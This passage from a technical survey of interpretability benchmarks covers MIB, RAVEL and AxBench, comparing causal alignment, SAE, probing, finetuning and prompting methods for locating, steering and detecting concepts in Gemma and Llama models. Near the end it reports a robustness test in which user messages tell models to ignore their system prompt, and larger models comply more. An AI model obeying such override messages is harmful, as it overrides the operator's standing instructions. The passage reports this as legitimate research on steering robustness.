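Here b is the base input, c is the input that supplies the new value, and X is the variable. Mueller and colleagues exclude pairs if the model answers either input incorrectly before any swap.

Half of MIB's addition pairs are random. The rest are like 17 + 75 paired with 11 + 71, where replacing the carry has to change the answer. Here the expected answer is 82, which is also the sum of 11 and 71, so copying the entire vector could pass. Copying it would fail on the pair in the table.

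No method did well on the carry variable. On Llama-3.1 8B, DAS averaged 54% across layers and reached 65% at its best layer, compared with 35% and 45% for swapping the full vector. On Gemma 2 2B, the results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues think the difference comes from how the models tokenize numbers, since only Llama treats a two-digit number as one token. The models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. Other variables were much easier to isolate. In simple multiple-choice questions, DAS changed the position of the correct option with 93% accuracy at the best Gemma layer and 91% at the best Llama layer.

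### RAVEL scores in MIB

For RAVEL, the algorithm has one variable each for a city's continent, country and language, plus one for the attribute the prompt asks about. Half of the prompts ask about the target attribute, so the accuracy is much like RAVEL's Disentangle score, and an empty swap should again get about 50%.

Mueller and colleagues tried the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt at every layer, and kept the better of the two. The table gives the average over layers in percent, with the best single layer in brackets.

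| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DBM on neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| DBM on PCA | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| DBM on SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
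| Full vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

The averages include layers where the model may not represent the attribute at the chosen token, so they partly measure how many layers a method works on. The best-layer figures are closer to what someone would get after choosing a layer carefully. DAS scores highest on both measures, but even its best layer for country scores only about a third of the way from 50 to 100. On average, the SAE features do no better than an empty swap for country. They score higher for continent, but their 64 is only slightly above what Muratore and Mathis got from random subspaces.

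The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer here than in the original RAVEL, because the same kind of trained mask selects both. Averaged over layers, neurons scored one to four points higher than SAE features in all six RAVEL columns. At the best layer, SAE features scored one point higher for continent and language on Gemma and lower in the other four columns. Neurons also had the higher layer average in all ten comparisons on addition and multiple-choice questions.

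This result counts against the idea that SAEs recover the units in which a model computes, because turning the vector into thousands of features should have made it easier to find a good mask but didn't. But we learn little from it about whether anyone can understand the neurons in the mask, and a mask that includes most of the neurons, as one did in GPT-2 small, hardly explains anything.

Mueller and colleagues also tested only public SAEs, from Gemma Scope and a similar set for Llama, and did not tune any method exhaustively. SAEBench found differences between SAE designs, so a better SAE might close a gap of a few points. People often use SAEs to look for concepts that nobody has listed, but MIB doesn't test this because the task gives the researcher the variable in advance.

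Results from a newer method suggest that learning features without labels isn't the problem in itself. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's activations into thousands of regions, learned from 100 million activations without labels. Each region has a centre and ten directions along which activations inside it tend to vary, so a feature can be a location as well as a direction. On MIB's RAVEL and multiple-choice tasks, the method beat DBM on five of eight variables across the models and was often competitive with DAS.

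Muratore and Mathis reduce the supervision that a DAS-like method needs. The researcher supplies a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should move the model between them, rather than an algorithm that computes the expected answer for every pair. For the carry, the list contains the sum with a carry and the sum without one. The training targets come from the unmodified model's probabilities. With the same amount of data and training, the method matched supervised alignment on MIB. It also lets researchers study a variable on questions that the model gets wrong, where labels taken from the right answers would be misleading.

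### Better scores from nonlinear training

The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a shared task on MIB in 2025, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the causal variable track, submitting two variants of DAS. One adds a small neural network to the step that mixes features, and the other adds only the tanh function, which maps every value to between −1 and 1.

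| Method, on Llama-3.1 8B | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DAS with tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| DAS with a small network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

These are again layer averages, with the best layer in brackets. A gain of 8 to 12 points is large for this task, where DAS had beaten neurons by only 5 to 7 points on the same model. The small network added nothing to the gain from tanh. Tanh didn't help with the carry, averaging 53% against 54% for plain DAS, so the change didn't simply let the method produce any answer the researchers asked for.

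Arad and colleagues nevertheless ask for more controls, because a flexible featurizer may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. It is a little unclear how far this worry applies to the submissions. They describe the small network as active only during training, so an ordinary linear map would do the swapping in the test. If so, the best-known objection to nonlinear featurizers doesn't apply directly.

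### A featurizer that does the work itself

That objection comes from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, in which Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that an unrestricted featurizer can align almost any algorithm with almost any network. In terms of the addition example, the argument goes as follows:

1. Different inputs give different hidden vectors. The vector for "17 + 25" therefore identifies both numbers, even if the network never works out a carry.
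2. A featurizer with no limits can compute the carry from those numbers and store it as a separate feature.
3. After the swap, the features describe 17 + 25 without a carry. The inverse must turn this description into a hidden vector, and it is free to choose one that makes the network write "32".
4. The same trick works for every pair and for any other algorithm that solves the task. Perfect accuracy then says nothing about how the network does addition.

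The proof assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some hidden vector that can produce it. It also assumes that the set of inputs is countable and that the network solves the task and has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Text inputs are countable, and the first two assumptions seem roughly true of language models in practice.

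A proof that such a featurizer exists doesn't show that anyone could train one, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried to do so. They began with a small network that receives four short vectors and decides whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. They tested an algorithm that checks the two pairs separately. With linear maps, its accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which could suggest where the network holds the result. The drop disappeared with nonlinear maps, which were close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps got above 80% even on networks with random weights, on a task with only two possible answers.

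They then moved to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Nonlinear maps aligned the proposed algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. These maps could also align it with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every step, including before training began.

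The learned map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training set. In the small network, no map did better than about 50% on an algorithm that first copies the whole first vector. Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute this to their maps being too small.

### Replies and controls

Given the failure on new names, one control is to test every featurizer on entities it hasn't seen. RAVEL's Entity split already does this, and MIB's private test set does it for a similar task with names. This control catches memorised answers but may miss a featurizer that has learned a general rule. In the small network, the nonlinear maps generalised to new inputs, and a rule for carrying is easy to learn from two-digit sums.

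Other controls come from the older debate about probes. Researchers can apply Hewitt and Liang's random-label control to a featurizer, or report how accuracy rises with its complexity. They can also run the featurizer on an untrained network, as Geiger and colleagues did with DAS. If the score barely drops, the featurizer probably supplied the answer. None of these controls sets a limit on how complex a featurizer may be, and the literature on probes never settled on one either.

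Many researchers stay with linear maps, and Muratore and Mathis do so for this reason. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support: nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, although smaller networks trained on artificial tasks do have such representations. However, this evidence is limited because most searches have used linear tools. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also favours linear maps when there is a reason to expect linear features, but concedes that this preference has no formal justification. In its experiments, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

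### Linear maps can invent a variable too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier warning about linear swaps that work through a normally dormant pathway. A linear map can also link a signal for the carry to an unrelated direction that the model uses on other inputs, and the result will pass the swap test.

An invented vector of two numbers shows the trick. The first number, d, is 1 when the problem needs a carry and −1 when it doesn't, and the model ignores it. The second, s, is 0 for all the addition problems in the test, but the model subtracts 10 from its answer if s falls below −5 and adds 10 if s rises above 5. Let the featurizer compute

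feature 1 = d and feature 2 = s − 4d

For 17 + 25, the vector is (1, 0) and the features are (1, −4). Copying feature 1 from 30 + 47 changes the features to (−1, −4). Converting back gives d = −1 and s = −4 + 4 × (−1) = −8, so the model subtracts 10 and writes 32. The swap also works in the opposite direction, and it doesn't change the answer when both problems need a carry. Feature 1 is therefore a perfect carry feature as measured by interchange intervention accuracy, although the model never used d.

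Plain DAS would fail here because it can only rotate the vector, and swapping one rotated coordinate would move s by at most 1, which isn't enough to change the answer. The featurizer above succeeds because it also stretches the vector. Sutter and colleagues therefore added to DAS an unrestricted linear map on just two of the rotated dimensions. They also prove that rotations alone can create such features, but under stricter conditions.

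To test a case where they were confident of the right answer, they invented a grammar rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Training on English should not teach a model this rule. The modified DAS still found a feature in Pythia-1B for which swapping in the value from a sentence about a woman made "are" more likely after "The man next to the counter".

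They then turned to MIB's carry task on Llama-3.1 8B. The modified method changed the answer by 10 far more reliably than a rotation could, but two checks suggest that the feature it found is not the model's own carry. First, they placed problems at points across the two-dimensional plane the method had found and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with a carry were separated from those without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For a real feature, such as whether a verb's subject is singular or plural, the prompts already lie in the region that produces their usual output. Second, they deleted the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after deleting random planes.

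The deletion test is not conclusive on its own, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But Sutter and colleagues could also link the same carry signal to changes other than 10, which would make no sense if the direction were part of a procedure for carrying. *MIB* had predicted that beating its baselines on this task would require genuine progress, but a method can apparently beat them by connecting two unrelated directions. A new best score on the carry therefore needs these checks before anyone treats it as a discovery about how Llama adds.

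## AxBench: putting a concept into an answer that still follows the instruction

In RAVEL and MIB, every swap has a right answer that researchers know in advance. People who steer a chatbot usually want something looser, such as useful advice on filing taxes that also mentions apple trees. Many answers would do, so *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade them. It also tests detection, which means telling texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The paper compares interpretability methods with prompting on both steering and detection, and with finetuning on steering only. Neither prompting nor finetuning requires understanding the model's internals.

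### Concepts and texts

The concepts are descriptions of Gemma Scope SAE features from Neuronpedia, such as "terms related to apple trees". Wu and colleagues took 500 for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each concept therefore comes with an SAE feature that supposedly represents it, while the other methods must learn the concept from examples. This helps the SAE if the description is right and hurts it if the description is wrong.

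The examples are 144 short texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. Each text consists of an instruction and a response. For the positive half, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini classifies the concept as ordinary text, code or mathematics, then responds to instructions of that kind and includes the concept in each response. The Gemma model under test writes the negative half from prompts that don't mention the concept. All concepts share these negatives, which saves money. According to Stanford NLP's *AxBench* code repository, a new dataset costs less than one cent per concept.

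The detection test adds hard negatives, texts that use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense. For a concept about financial institutions, a hard negative might describe a picnic on a river bank. gpt-4o-mini produces them by listing phrases related to the concept, picking out those with several meanings, and writing texts that use one of the other meanings. The training data contain no hard negatives.

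### The methods

Most of the interpretability methods produce a single vector w for each concept. They steer by adding it to the residual stream at every token, and they detect by measuring how far each token's hidden vector points along it:

steering: new hᵢ = hᵢ + α × w

detection: scoreᵢ = hᵢ · w

Here i is the token's position and α is the steering factor. A detector gives one score for the whole text, so it has to combine the token scores. Wu and colleagues describe this step once as taking the highest score and once as taking the average. A text with token scores of 0, 0, 8 and 0 gets 8 by the first rule and 2 by the second, so averaging lowers the score of a text that mentions the concept only once.

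Difference-in-means takes the average hidden vector over the tokens of the positive texts and subtracts the average over the negative ones. A linear probe learns w by classifying each token as coming from a positive or a negative text. Every token in a positive text counts as positive, including words like "the". Neither method accounts for how adding the vector changes the model's output.

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, uses one vector for both jobs and trains it on the model's output. Its detection score is aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. During training, it averages the k highest scores in the text and adds w to every token with that strength:

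new hᵢ = hᵢ + (average of the k highest scores) × w

loss = −log P(the response containing the concept) + λ × (sum of all the other scores)

If the scores are 0, 3, 0, 5 and 1, and k is 2, the method adds 4w to every token, where 4 is the average of the two highest scores. The remaining score, 1, adds a penalty to the loss. The first part of the loss favours a vector that makes the model write about the concept. The penalty pushes the scores towards zero at all but a few tokens, which should make the vector a better detector. In the steering test, a chosen factor α replaces the average.

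The SAE needs no training on the 144 texts. It detects a concept by the activation of the feature whose description supplied that concept, and steers by adding that feature's decoder direction, the vector the SAE normally uses to write the feature back into the residual stream. A variant, SAE-A, instead uses the feature that best separates the positive training texts from the negative ones.

Wu and colleagues also entered three kinds of finetuning. Full finetuning adjusts all the model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a small trainable correction, so the layer computes xW + xAB, where A and B are narrow matrices with few numbers to train. LoReFT edits hidden vectors instead of weights:

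new h = h + (hA + b − hR)Rᵀ

The columns of R span a small subspace, and hR gives the coordinates of h within it. LoReFT replaces those coordinates with hA + b, a learned function of h, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The change can therefore differ between inputs, whereas a steering vector always moves h in the same direction.

For prompting, gpt-4o-mini writes a prompt for each concept, which goes before the user's instruction in Gemma's input. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated this procedure with prompts averaging 93 tokens and scored 1.079 on Gemma 2 9B, close to the 1.075 that Wu and colleagues reported for layer 20. The trained methods also rely on gpt-4o-mini, which wrote the responses they are trained on.

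### Scoring a steered answer

For each concept, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of typical chatbot requests. The steered model answers each instruction at 14 different steering factors, in up to 128 tokens per answer. They use five of the instructions to choose the best factor for that concept and the other five to compute its score. With so many factors and so few instructions, a factor will sometimes come out best by luck, and scoring it on new instructions keeps that luck from inflating the result.

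The judge, again gpt-4o-mini, gives each answer a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept, for how well it relates to the instruction, and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

It counts as 0 if any rating is 0.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
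| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With an ordinary average, the last two rows would score 1.33, higher than an answer that was passable on everything. With the harmonic mean, a model scores 0 if it talks only about apple trees or if it ignores them and gives perfect tax advice. An intervention that does nothing therefore scores close to 0 on AxBench, compared with about 50% on RAVEL.

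A single answer cannot score between 0 and 1, so if a method averages 0.165, at most 16.5% of its answers scored above 0. The share would be 16.5% if those answers all scored exactly 1, and about 8% if they all scored 2.

### What "following the instruction" means

The instruction rating measures whether an answer is relevant to the request, not whether the model did what the user asked. The judge gives an unrelated answer 0, a loosely related answer 1 and an answer clearly on topic 2. If the instruction is to list five ways of saving water in one sentence each, three rambling paragraphs about saving water could still get a 2.

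Instruction following has a stricter meaning in most other research. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a set of around 500 prompts with 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists several successors with more varied constraints, combined in more complicated ways. These tests have the opposite weakness, because a program that counts words will accept a long enough answer on the wrong subject.

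Researchers have also steered models to obey such constraints. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus a demand for valid JSON. They averaged the difference in activations at the last token of the prompt, scaled it to length one and called the result u. In a new answer, they added c × u at each token, with

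c = (average value of h · u on prompts with the constraint) − (current value of h · u)

The push is therefore stronger the further the model is from its usual state under the constraint. When the prompt didn't mention the constraint, the models met about 10% of format constraints by accident and about 30% with steering. When the prompt did mention it, steering noticeably helped two of the four models. To check relevance separately, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write five yes/no questions about each request and answer them for each response.

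A method can do well at steering toward concepts but fail at enforcing format constraints. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained a single steering vector in much the same way as ReFT-r1. On the layer 20 concepts, it scored 0.504 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.633 on 9B, almost the same as ReFT-r1. With the same kind of vector, the 2B model followed IFEval's format constraints 10.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% without steering, and the 9B model 13.4%, compared with 11.4%. Putting the constraint in the prompt achieved 66.8% and 85.7%, respectively.

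The comparison is a little unfair to the vector because Heyman and Vandeputte fixed its strength on IFEval, whereas AxBench picks the best of 14 strengths. One fixed vector also can't express constraints that contain a number, such as how many sections to write, but removing those constraints barely helped. Adding a topic may be easier than imposing a format, since a constant push towards apple-tree vocabulary can work at almost any point in an answer, while a closing quotation mark has to come at the end.

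### Steering results

The table gives the average steering score out of 2.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full finetuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
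| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting has the highest average score, but its lead comes entirely from the larger model. On Gemma 2 2B, LoReFT matched it. The 9B model follows prompts better, and prompting scored about 0.35 higher on it than on the 2B model, while LoReFT scored only about 0.06 higher and LoRA slightly lower.

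ReFT-r1 did much better than the other single vectors, especially in the earlier of the two layers. A vector added at the later layer has less remaining computation to influence, which may explain the drop. However, each layer also has its own list of concepts, which could account for some of the difference.

Wu and colleagues also report each method's win rate against the SAE. ReFT-r1's was 81.8%, while difference-in-means had only 58.7%, not far from an even 50%. By the arithmetic above, at most about a quarter of the answers steered with difference-in-means scored above zero, and at most about a sixth of those steered with the SAE. In response to the low SAE score, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the features differently and got SAEs close to LoRA's score. Other researchers have questioned the judge.

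Heyman and Vandeputte's results break the scores down by rating, which shows where prompting loses points. On the layer 20 concepts, the prompted models averaged:

| Model | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 | 0.720 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 | 1.054 |

Prompted answers nearly always stayed on topic, but they often left the concept out or barely included it. Their fluency ratings averaged only a little above 1, which is odd because prompting doesn't interfere with the model's activations. All the steering methods in the same comparison averaged between 0.94 and 1.14, so their fluency ratings differed little. Low fluency does limit the overall scores, since an answer with a fluency of 1 can't score more than 1.5 however good it is otherwise.

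### Stronger steering, less relevant answers

Wu and colleagues found that raising the steering factor lowered the instruction rating for every method. In later layers, stronger steering generally raised the concept rating. In earlier layers, it raised the concept rating only up to a point, after which the rating fell. Moderate factors gave the best overall scores.

The steering formula explains this pattern. The vector αw doesn't depend on the user's request, so as α grows, the vector begins to outweigh the part of the residual stream that does. When α is low, the model gives tax advice without mentioning apple trees, but when α is high, it writes about apple trees whatever the user asked.

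Methods with similar overall scores can make this trade-off differently. On Gemma 2 2B, Heyman and Vandeputte's best method beat prompting by 0.871 to 0.720. Its concept rating was higher (1.064 against 0.719), but its instruction rating was lower (1.427 against 1.760). This counts as an improvement on AxBench because prompting was weak on the concept. A company that wanted its chatbot to mention a product occasionally without annoying customers might still prefer prompting.

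The scores also don't show how sensitive a method is to the steering factor, because each concept gets its own factor, picked after the judge has graded answers at all 14 strengths. Someone steering towards a new concept would have to repeat that search or accept a worse result, while prompting requires no such search.

### Good detectors that steer badly

The detection test produces a very different ranking. The table puts each method's average AUROC next to its average steering score.

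| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE-A (feature chosen on training texts) | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE (feature chosen by description) | 0.695 | 0.165 |

In the detection test, prompting means asking a language model to rate how strongly the concept is present in the text. Counting words means training a simple classifier on how often each word appears, without using Gemma.

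The linear probe detects concepts almost as well as anything in the table but is nearly useless for steering. An invented example with a vector of two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first number, and the formality of the text adds the same amount, anywhere from −3 to 3, to both numbers. The ideal probe subtracts the second number from the first. This cancels out formality and detects the concept perfectly, giving 1 when it is present and 0 when it isn't. But steering with this probe means adding (1, −1), which lowers the second number, and the concept never does that. The probe uses the second number only to correct for formality, and changing it may do something unrelated or harmful. Difference-in-means would find (1, 0), which is the right direction for steering, even though formality would make it a worse detector.

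SAE-A is a cleaner comparison because it uses the same SAEs and changes only how features are selected. Selecting features by how well they detect the concept raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that activates on texts about a concept may not make the model write about it. The original RAVEL comparison selected its SAE features in a way that had the same weakness.

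Training on the model's output helps with steering but doesn't guarantee success. The supervised steering vector in the table is trained directly to make responses containing the concept more likely, yet it had the worst steering score of all. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector towards the same goal, but varied the steering factor during training and searched more carefully for good settings. Their vector averaged 0.650 over the same four sets of concepts, compared with 0.026 for the earlier vector. A method can therefore score low on AxBench because of how it was trained, even when it is capable of much more.

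### What the word-counting score says about the texts

A classifier that counts words, using no information from Gemma, came within 0.03 of the best detector. Texts written to include apple trees contain words like "orchard" and "blossom", which rarely appear in ordinary answers to unrelated instructions. Hard negatives should make detection harder, but the words around an ambiguous word often show which meaning is intended. For example, a text about a river bank is likely to mention water.

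A classifier could also do well by learning to tell two models' styles apart, because gpt-4o-mini wrote every positive response in the training data and Gemma wrote every negative one. This would help less in the test, where gpt-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives. If half the negatives were hard, a detector that recognised only which model wrote a text would be right about the easy half and would have to guess on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.75. Word counting scored 0.914, so unless hard negatives are rare, it must have learned something about the concepts too.

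Differences in style could do more damage in steering. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on texts by Gemma from the average on texts by gpt-4o-mini, so the result includes whatever distinguishes the two models' writing as well as the concept. Adding it would push Gemma partly towards gpt-4o-mini's style, which the judge does not reward. Nobody has measured how much this contributes to the method's weak steering score. One way to find out would be to have the same model write both halves of the training data.

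An AUROC of 0.94 in this test is therefore weak evidence that a vector captures how Gemma represents a concept, since a word count alone reaches 0.914. A low score is more informative. The SAE feature with the matching description gets 0.695 on the same texts, so either the description is wrong or the feature misses many cases. However, the word counter had 144 labelled examples, while the SAE had only the description.

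The test also has a far higher share of positive texts than the texts a monitor would check in practice. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the texts with a concept and 10% of those without it. With equal numbers of each, nine out of ten flags are correct. With 100 negatives for every positive, there are 10 false flags for every 0.9 correct ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. AUROC would be the same in both cases. The AxBench repository includes a version of the detection test with this 100 to 1 ratio.

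### Catching up with prompting

Several later methods have closed much of the gap in steering without using SAEs. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Their objective, RePS, trains a vector so that adding it to the activations makes the answer with the concept more likely, and removing its direction makes the plain answer more likely. A single vector trained this way averaged 0.720, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1. More than half of that gain came from a better training recipe, which raised the score to 0.650 even with the ordinary objective.

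In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to produce steering vectors, rather than training one vector per concept. The network takes a description of the concept and Gemma's activations on the user's request, and produces a vector for that request. Trained on about 16,000 concepts, it scored 0.742 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.091 on 9B, slightly above prompting on the same concepts. On concepts outside its training set, it scored 0.608 and 0.934, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091.

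HyperSteer ranks first on the public leaderboard with an average of 0.917, which covers only the two layer 20 sets. Prompting averages 0.903 on those two sets, so HyperSteer leads it by about 0.014. The leaderboard's figure for prompting is lower, at 0.894, because it averages all four sets.

Heyman and Vandeputte started from what a prompt does inside the model. They compared activations on the same answer with and without the steering prompt, and found that the prompt changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. An ordinary steering vector makes the same change everywhere. Their method learns a strength for each token from the token's own activations:

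new h = h + α × ReLU(h · v + b) × w

The vector v and the number b determine where to steer, and w determines the direction. When applied at every layer and trained to reproduce the activations that a prompt would have caused, this method scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, above prompting on both. On IFEval's format constraints, it reached 61.2% and 71.3% compliance, much better than a constant vector but still below prompting.

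The gap between prompting and steering may reopen in larger models. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested 100 of the concepts on Gemma 3 12B and 27B, with answers of up to 768 tokens. Prompting scored 1.486 and 1.547, while their best steering vector scored 1.230 and 1.269. LoReFT, the strongest trained method in the original comparison, fell to 0.651 and 0.436 when trained with the RePS objective, although they suggest a more thorough search for settings might have raised its scores.

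They also asked the models to avoid a concept, replacing the concept rating with 2 minus that rating. Prompting was better at this too, except when user messages tried to override it. To test this, they took 20 rules that a program could check and wrote user messages telling the model to ignore its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.561 on Gemma 2 9B, 0.427 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.275 on Gemma 3 27B. They attribute the decline to the larger models being better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The RePS vector scored 0.870 on the 12B model and 0.734 on the 27B one. On Gemma 2 9B, its advantage depended on the layer. It scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, slightly worse than the prompt.

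## The dispute over how sparse autoencoders scored on AxBench

SAEs averaged 0.165 out of 2 for steering on AxBench. Either SAE features steer poorly, or AxBench used the wrong ones. AxBench's concepts are Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features, so a wrong description would lower the score even if the feature steers well towards a different concept.

Wu and colleagues concede in the AxBench paper that label quality is a concern. They tried to improve selection with SAE-A, which uses the feature that best detects the concept in the training texts. It steered slightly worse than the original SAE method in three of the four sets of concepts, and in the fourth the score rose only from 0.140 to 0.143. So either SAE features steer badly even when they match the concept, or matching them to texts is the wrong way to choose them.

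### Features that respond and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the SAE features were selected the wrong way. Some features mainly respond to a concept in the text the model reads, and others mainly make the model write about it. A description based on what activates a feature doesn't show which kind it is.

To measure the difference, they first find the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most. They do this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, the one that turns a hidden vector into scores for the next token, directly to the feature's decoder direction. They then compute two scores:

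input score = share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among the 20

output score = P(with the feature turned up) − P(without), where P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

P refers to whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest as the next token after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". For a highly ranked token the bracket is almost 1, so the output score is roughly how much the feature raises that token's probability. Computing the score takes a single run of the model and no examples of the concept.

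One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B activates on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is close to zero. Turning it up has no effect at first, then makes the model repeat "school" as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it makes the model continue "She saw a" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found that few scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores.

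Features with high output scores also put more of their 20 tokens into longer texts, as expected, since the output score measures the same tokens. AxBench is a better test because a judge reads the answers and looks for the concept. The table shows the scores on Gemma 2 9B after dropping features below a minimum output score.

| SAE features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
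| Rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. It puts SAEs ahead of ReFT-r1's 0.401 at layer 31 and not far behind its 0.630 at layer 20. But some of the increase over the published results came from the rerun, before any filtering. The filter accounts for about a quarter of the increase at layer 31 and about 70% at layer 20.

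They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher starting point. They drew instructions for ordinary text from another collection and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of gpt-4o-mini. They also averaged each rating over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages. Suppose one answer has the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the reverse, with 0, 2 and 2. Both answers score 0 under AxBench's method. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2, although neither answer both includes the concept and follows the instruction. Averaging first can only raise a score or leave it unchanged, so the comparison with ReFT-r1's published numbers favours the SAEs by an unknown amount.

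The filter also removes concepts. If the apple tree feature has a low output score, the SAE's average excludes apple trees, but the other methods' published scores still include them. A fairer comparison would score ReFT-r1 only on the concepts whose features passed the filter. The filter shows which SAE features are worth using, but it doesn't provide a way to steer towards a concept whose feature failed.

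### Do more interpretable features steer better?

If bad descriptions were the main problem, SAEs whose features are easier to describe should steer better. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's test of feature descriptions and steering with AxBench's procedure.

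They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if both put every pair of SAEs in the same order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The coefficient was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among SAEs with about 50 active features per token (0.54) and absent among those with 520 or more.

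Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much they change the model's predictions. For the k most likely next tokens, they calculate

C = −(average log probability of the k tokens)

with and without the feature turned up, and prefer the features for which C changes most in either direction. This criterion doesn't look at which tokens become more likely, so it uses no information about the concept at all.

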